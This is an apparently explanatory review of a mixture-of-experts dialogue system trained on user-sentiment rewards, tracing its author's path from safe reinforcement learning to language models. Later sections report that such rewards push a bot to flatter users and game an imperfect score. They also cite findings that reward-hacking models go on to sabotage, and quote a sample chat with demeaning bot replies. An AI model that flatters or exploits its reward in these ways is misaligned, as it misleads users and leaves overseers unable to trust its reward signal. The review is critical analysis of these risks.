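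| Algorithm | Reddit, model-free | Reddit, model-based | Cornell, model-free | Cornell, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.53 | 4.25 | −1.32 | 1.47 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.97 | 4.13 | −1.55 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of Q-functions | 0.10 | 4.06 | −1.51 | 0.21 |
| KL-control | 0.31 | 3.69 | −1.46 | −0.07 |
| SAIQL | 0.81 | 4.65 | −1.34 | 2.61 |
| FtLE | 1.14 | 4.59 | −0.39 | 3.51 |
| MoE-VRL | 0.72 | 4.46 | −0.58 | 3.62 |

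It is unclear how these numbers are scaled. In both papers, a message's sentiment score lies between −1 and 1, and Gupta and colleagues define the total as a discounted sum over five messages. That sum cannot exceed 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096 = 3.36, but several of the reported totals do.

The sentiment formula in an appendix to the ICLR paper may explain the totals. It combines six classifier outputs, with weights of 0.5 for positive sentiment, 0.5 for joy, 1 for optimism, −0.5 for negative sentiment, −0.5 for anger and −1 for sadness. If the outputs are probabilities, one message can score up to 1.5, and the discounted total can reach 5.04. The totals would also fit if the team added scores of at most 1 without discounting, for a maximum of 5. Neither paper specifies which calculation was used, so the scores can be compared within one table but not across the two papers.

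### Did the managers plan ahead?

Gupta and colleagues also tested a "bandit", a manager with γ set to 0 that chooses replies only for their immediate reward. It scored 4.3 on Reddit and 1.3 on Cornell, about the same as model-based IQL's 4.25 and 1.47. The other three standard methods did no better than the bandit on Reddit and clearly worse on Cornell. The team called this surprising and wrote that the standard methods were perhaps "not exactly helping in planning at all".

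Predicting the user's answer raised IQL's score on Reddit from 0.53 (model-free) to 4.25 (model-based), but a manager that ignored everything after the next message did equally well. Most of the benefit on Reddit can therefore come from anticipating one reaction, without planning further ahead.

The new algorithms beat the bandit when they used the user model, which Gupta and colleagues take as a hint that the algorithms planned ahead. The evidence is weak on Reddit, where SAIQL's lead of 0.35 is about twice its standard error and MoE-VRL's lead of 0.16 is smaller than its standard error. On Cornell, the leads range from 1.3 to 2.3 points, far too large to be due to chance.

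But something other than planning could explain the Cornell gains. Gupta and colleagues write that only the primitive model supplied replies in the experiment with the bandit and the standard methods, while the new algorithms used all ten experts. A manager with 50 varied candidates can find a more pleasing reply than one with a narrower selection, even if it doesn't plan beyond the next message. Their description is not entirely consistent, since they also count how often IQL chose each of the ten experts. Even if every manager had the same candidates, the new algorithms were trained differently, which might have improved their estimates of immediate reward.

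Conversation lengths also count against planning as the main explanation. The median Cornell conversation has three utterances, enough for one bot reply between two user messages, so at least half of the Cornell training conversations contain no delayed effect for the manager to learn from. Reddit conversations have a median of seven utterances and contain more delayed effects, yet the gains there were much smaller. This is not decisive, because Reddit scores may have had little room to rise.

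A cleaner test would run FtLE or MoE-VRL twice with the same 50 candidates, once with γ at 0.8 and once at 0. Gupta and colleagues do not report one. They do count how often each expert was chosen. On the Cornell dataset, IQL and MoE-VRL spread their choices fairly evenly, while the ensemble method relied heavily on a few experts. These counts can't replace the test, because a manager that picked at random would have the most even spread.

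### Ratings by people

Eighty people gave about 600 ratings of Reddit conversations from six of the bots, which is 100 ratings per bot and one per conversation. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Bot | Fluency | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| KL-control | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| IQL | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| SAIQL | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| FtLE | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| MoE-VRL | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Every bot trained with reinforcement learning did far better on sentiment than behavioural cloning, which only imitates the recorded conversations. This is the clearest result in the table, and it agrees with the simulated tests, where behavioural cloning scored −0.65 on Reddit.

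The human ratings only partly support Gupta and colleagues' statement that the algorithms built for the experts seemed to do better than the standard ones on both measures. FtLE did, but it beat IQL by only 0.04 on each, which could easily be chance with 100 conversations per bot. IQL, a standard algorithm, scored higher than both SAIQL and MoE-VRL on both measures. SAIQL had the best model-based score on Reddit in the simulated test, but people gave it the lowest sentiment score of the five bots with reinforcement learning. It scored 0.15 below IQL, a little over twice the standard error, so the difference is probably real.

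Gupta and colleagues present the sentiment column as the improvement in sentiment over the conversation, but raters judged whether the conversation had a positive sentiment, with "joyful, optimistic, happy" given as examples on the form. A bot could do well by being cheerful itself, whether or not the user's mood changed. For fluency, raters reported how many sentences looked like gibberish, which is an easy standard to meet. FtLE, the top-rated bot for fluency, wrote "Mine is an hour and 8.5 hours" in a sample chat about commuting and repeated it in its next reply.

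The raters did not judge the bandit, so there is no human evidence on whether planning beyond the next message made the conversations better.

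## How does the paper fit into Chow's move from safe control to language models?

Before he worked on chatbots, Chow studied how to keep a learning system from doing harm while it pursues its goal. He finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2017, spent two years at DeepMind and then joined Google Research. His Google Research profile describes his field as risk-sensitive, safe and robust control, with uses in robotics, power systems and personalised recommendation. The dialogue papers use much of the same mathematics but leave out the limits on harm.

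### Limiting the worst cases

An average can hide rare but serious harm. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 conversations, with a harm score of 0 in 95 of them, 2 in four and 12 in one. Its average is 0.2, the same as that of a chatbot that scores 0.2 in every conversation and seriously harms none of its users.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, dealt with this problem by limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst cases. For a loss Z and a confidence level α,

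CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) },

where (Z − ν)⁺ is the amount by which Z exceeds ν, or 0 if it does not. With α at 0.95, the formula gives the average of the worst 5 per cent. (The paper's text calls this the worst "α-fraction", which would be 95 per cent.) The five worst conversations of the erratic chatbot average (4 × 2 + 12) / 5 = 4, while the steady one stays at 0.2. Plain value at risk, an older measure, is the smallest loss that covers at least 95 per cent of cases. For the erratic chatbot it is 0, so a limit on it would miss the harm entirely.

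The policy has to minimise its expected cost while keeping the CVaR of a separate harm score at or below a limit, β. The algorithm puts a price, λ, on breaking the limit and minimises

expected cost + λ · (CVaR − β).

The penalty for harm rises while the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under. The policy also tracks the total harm so far, because the right choice may depend on it. Chow and his co-authors proved that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies. In a test on recommending advertisements, the algorithms kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target.

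### A safety budget

A policy trained with a price on violations becomes safe only in the long run and may break the limit many times while it is learning. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted every intermediate policy to be safe as well. Their problem is to

minimise E[Σ c(xₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ d(xₜ)] ≤ d₀,

where c is the ordinary cost of taking action aₜ in state xₜ, d is the harm in that state, and d₀ is the budget for harm over the whole run.

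The budget covers the whole run, but the policy chooses one action at a time. To connect the two, the team used a Lyapunov function, L(x), an idea from control theory, where engineers use such functions to track the energy that a system loses. Here L(x) acts as an allowance for harm from state x onwards. It starts no higher than d₀ and is 0 at the end of the run. At every state the policy has to satisfy

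d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x),

where x′ is the next state. In words, the harm now plus the expected allowance afterwards must not exceed the present allowance. If every step obeys this rule, the expected total harm cannot exceed L at the start, and so it stays within the budget.

The method builds L by starting with a safe policy and distributing that policy's unused budget. If the safe policy causes expected harm D and a run lasts T steps on average, the simplest version adds (d₀ − D) / T to the allowance for each step.

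For example, suppose a chatbot may give 0.10 insulting replies per five-turn conversation on average, and the safe policy gives 0.05. Each turn gets an extra 0.01, so L starts at 0.05 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. The bot can answer the user's opening message politely, which leads to a state where L is 0.08, or teasingly, which leads to one where L is 0.25 because the chat may turn nasty. No harm has happened yet, so d is 0. If the bot teases with probability p, the rule requires

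0.08(1 − p) + 0.25p ≤ 0.10,

so p can be at most 2/17, or about 12 per cent. The original safe policy teased half as often.

The method can miss the best safe policy unless the starting policy is close enough to it, a condition the team admitted is hard to check. Their experiments used two-dimensional planning tasks, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extended the approach to continuous control. But the 2018 paper's introduction also gives an example of a product for the public, a recommender system that must not show people harmful or offensive items.

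### A dialogue manager without a budget

The MoE-LM has no equivalent of d, d₀ or β. Its manager maximises the expected total user-satisfaction reward and may choose any candidate. KL-control does penalise departures from the original model, but that model was trained on film scripts and Reddit. The nine experts also include one for anger and one for negative sentiment, so hostile replies are among the candidates by design.

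Chow and colleagues changed their position on safety between versions. In the checklist at the end of the 2022 preprint, they answered that the question about discussing negative societal impacts did not apply, because their abstract approach was "unrelated to any negative impact applications". Their plans for future work did not mention safety. In the ICLR version, they added preventing harmful behaviour through safety constraints to those plans.

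In 2023, Gupta and colleagues still listed such constraints as future work. They did point out that a bot that learns by talking to people may expose them to unwanted output, and that learning from recorded conversations avoids this. But that protection ends once the trained bot starts talking to users.

One of their published sample chats shows why this matters. A user says men turn her down because they are "not attracted to black girls", and the bot answers that it is considering "going out with one of those". Later it advises her to "go get laid" to find a real relationship. The chat is one of eight samples from the MoE-VRL bot, too few to show how often such replies occur.

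DialoGPT, the simulated user, generated no objection to either remark. Its messages in this chat were bleak, and one was an incoherent comment about rape, so the bot's reward was probably low. But the reward measures the user's mood and has no term for insults, so the bot would score well if a user laughed along with a demeaning reply.

### Is a happy user a good goal?

User sentiment is a convenient reward because every message provides a score without the user having to fill in a form. It is also close to the real aim when someone wants company or comfort. Human raters found the bots trained on it much more positive than the bot that only imitated recorded conversations.

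A pleasing reply can be a bad one. A user who failed a driving test may respond more happily to "The examiner was obviously unfair" than to "You hit the kerb, so practise parking". Rewarding the manager for happier responses encourages it to flatter, agree and avoid unwelcome subjects. The test conversations end after five turns, so if the user failed another driving test a month later, the score would not change. Better planning does not remove this problem, and planning further ahead could make the manager better at steering the user towards pleasant but useless exchanges.

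Reward hacking occurs when a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Khalaf and colleagues on systems that use an imperfect score to steer a trained model's output. As such a system relies more on the score, true quality first rises and then falls, and Khalaf and colleagues prove that this decline is often inevitable. The MoE-LM's manager also uses an imperfect score to pick from 20 or 50 candidate replies, so giving it more candidates could make its replies worse even as their predicted scores improve.

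Yang and colleagues also cite evidence from Taylor and colleagues that models which learn to exploit rewards may go on to misbehave more seriously, including by sabotage. That finding is harder to apply here because it concerns language models that write their own text, and the dialogue manager does not write its own. Neither result measures flattery by a bot trained on users' moods, so the two support the general worry but do not show how large the effect would be.

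Most alignment training today relies on people's preferences instead, according to Srivastava and Aggarwal's *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. A rater comparing two answers to the driving-test message can prefer the honest one more easily than the person who has just failed. But raters can like flattery too, and Srivastava and Aggarwal count reward hacking among the problems that persist in this kind of training.

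### What a constraint could and could not fix

The MoE-LM would suit a safety budget well, because the system can check every candidate before the user sees one. With 20 candidates, the manager would choose probabilities p₁ to p₂₀ that

maximise Σ pᵢQᵢ subject to d(x) + Σ pᵢLᵢ ≤ L(x),

where Qᵢ is the predicted reward of candidate i and Lᵢ is the expected allowance after it. This is a small linear programme, and it always has a best solution that uses at most two of the candidates, provided that some choice satisfies the limit. Neither dialogue paper tried it.

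Such a rule could stop a joke that is likely to start a quarrel two turns later, which a filter that checks one sentence at a time would miss. But an average budget of 0.10 insults per conversation still allows two conversations in every 100 to contain five insults each. A limit on CVaR would add protection against harm concentrated in a few conversations.

But a constraint only restricts harm that the harm score can detect. A classifier that detects insults will miss flattery, and scoring flattery would require judging whether the praise was deserved. Within its budget, the manager would still choose replies that elicit happy messages. The system would also need a harmless stock reply for turns on which every candidate is bad. The manager would have to learn L from recorded or simulated conversations, and if the simulated user tolerates insults that would start a quarrel with a real person,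 L will understate the risk.

### Chow's later language-model papers

Chow's next projects used larger models and more practical tasks, including recommendation, which the ICLR paper had named as a more realistic test. The abstracts published by Google Research go up to 2025.

*Factual and Personalized Recommendation Language Modeling with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a language model that recommends films. The model takes a vector summarising the user's past ratings from the MovieLens data and writes a personalised pitch for a film. The reward combines AI feedback scores for factual consistency, persuasiveness and fit with the user's tastes.

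The factuality score gives the model a reason not to invent attractions, which a reward for persuasion alone would not. But it is one part of a joint reward, not a limit like d₀, so a persuasive falsehood could still earn more reward than an accurate description if factuality has too little weight. Chow had criticised hand-picked reward weights in the dialogue paper. Yang and colleagues report that developers still usually combine goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness in a fixed weighted sum.

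*Embedding-Aligned Language Models* (2024) introduces EAGLE, an agent trained to steer a language model much larger than the one it is built on. EAGLE treats the large model as its environment and guides the text, step by step, towards a chosen region of a latent space. With MovieLens data, the team used it to describe films that would meet unmet demand among users, and to create variations on existing films with several desired attributes.

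*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with models that write several answers, from which a verifier picks one. Models are usually trained to make each answer as good as possible, which can be the wrong aim here. Suppose exactly one of two methods solves each problem, method A for 60 per cent of problems and method B for the rest, and the model cannot predict which. If it always uses A, it solves 60 per cent of problems however many answers it writes, whereas trying both methods would solve them all, given a perfect verifier.

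Chow and his co-authors therefore trained the model to improve the answer that the verifier would pick. With 32 answers per problem, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, improved from 26.8 to 30.8 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32 rose from 60.0 to 67.0 per cent. The gap between 30.8 and 67.0 per cent shows how much the result depends on the verifier's choice. The MoE-LM depends on its Q-function in the same way.

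*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) comes closest to the dialogue work. Its agent, PASTA, helps a user create a picture over several rounds by suggesting a varied set of expanded prompts in each. The team collected human raters' choices across rounds and used them to model different types of user. They trained the agent with a value function, as in the dialogue work. Human raters judged PASTA significantly better than the baseline methods.

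Two ideas from the MoE-LM recur in these projects. Best-of-N training and PASTA both depend on choosing from a varied set of candidates, although in PASTA the user influences the choice. EAGLE uses a small trained component to steer a larger model, as the dialogue manager does. This continuity is an inference from the methods, since the abstracts do not describe the projects as successors to the MoE-LM.

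### Does the action-space argument still hold?

Chow and colleagues justified the MoE-LM partly on the grounds that reinforcement learning is difficult when a bot has to choose among thousands of words at every step. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning in that setting. Yang and colleagues report that the full vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, is the default action space, and that the standard set-up is enough for strong results. Chow's recommendation and best-of-N papers also use reinforcement learning to retrain the language model itself, which Chow and colleagues had set out to avoid in the dialogue paper.

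The number of possible replies turned out to be a poor guide to the difficulty. A good pre-trained model gives nearly all its probability to a few sensible tokens at each step. If its uncertainty is typically equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens, a 20-token reply has about 4²⁰, or 10¹², plausible versions, instead of the 10⁸⁰ in the original argument. The usual algorithms don't search all of these. They sample some complete answers, score them and make the tokens in the better ones more likely. Srivastava and Aggarwal report that developers also use a KL penalty like the one in KL-control.

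Long answers remain difficult because, as Yang and colleagues note, when the only reward comes at the end, the chance of sampling a correct chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Some researchers still look for a smaller action space. In two related systems, BWArea and CoLA, a policy chooses from a compact set of latent actions and a separate language model turns these into tokens. Researchers have tested this approach only on moderately sized models. Choosing among complete pieces of text also remained in use in 2025, as in PASTA, whose actions are whole prompt expansions.

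The case for planning a whole conversation is stronger than the case based on vocabulary size. In the standard set-up that Yang and colleagues describe, an episode begins with a prompt and ends when the model finishes its answer. The discount factor is nearly always 1, but it covers only the rest of that answer. Such training therefore optimizes only the current turn of the conversation, like the "bandit" manager that Gupta and colleagues tested with γ at 0. Developers also train models to use search engines and other tools over many steps, but most rewards come from checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code, or from comparisons between answers. Success on these tasks and comparisons does not show that a model can plan a conversation around a person's reactions.

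A separate manager also has a practical advantage that does not depend on vocabulary size. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the amount of computation needed for reinforcement learning on models with billions of parameters as an obstacle to wider use. A small manager or an agent like EAGLE can learn while the large model stays unchanged, so a developer could use one to steer a model that would take too much computation to retrain.
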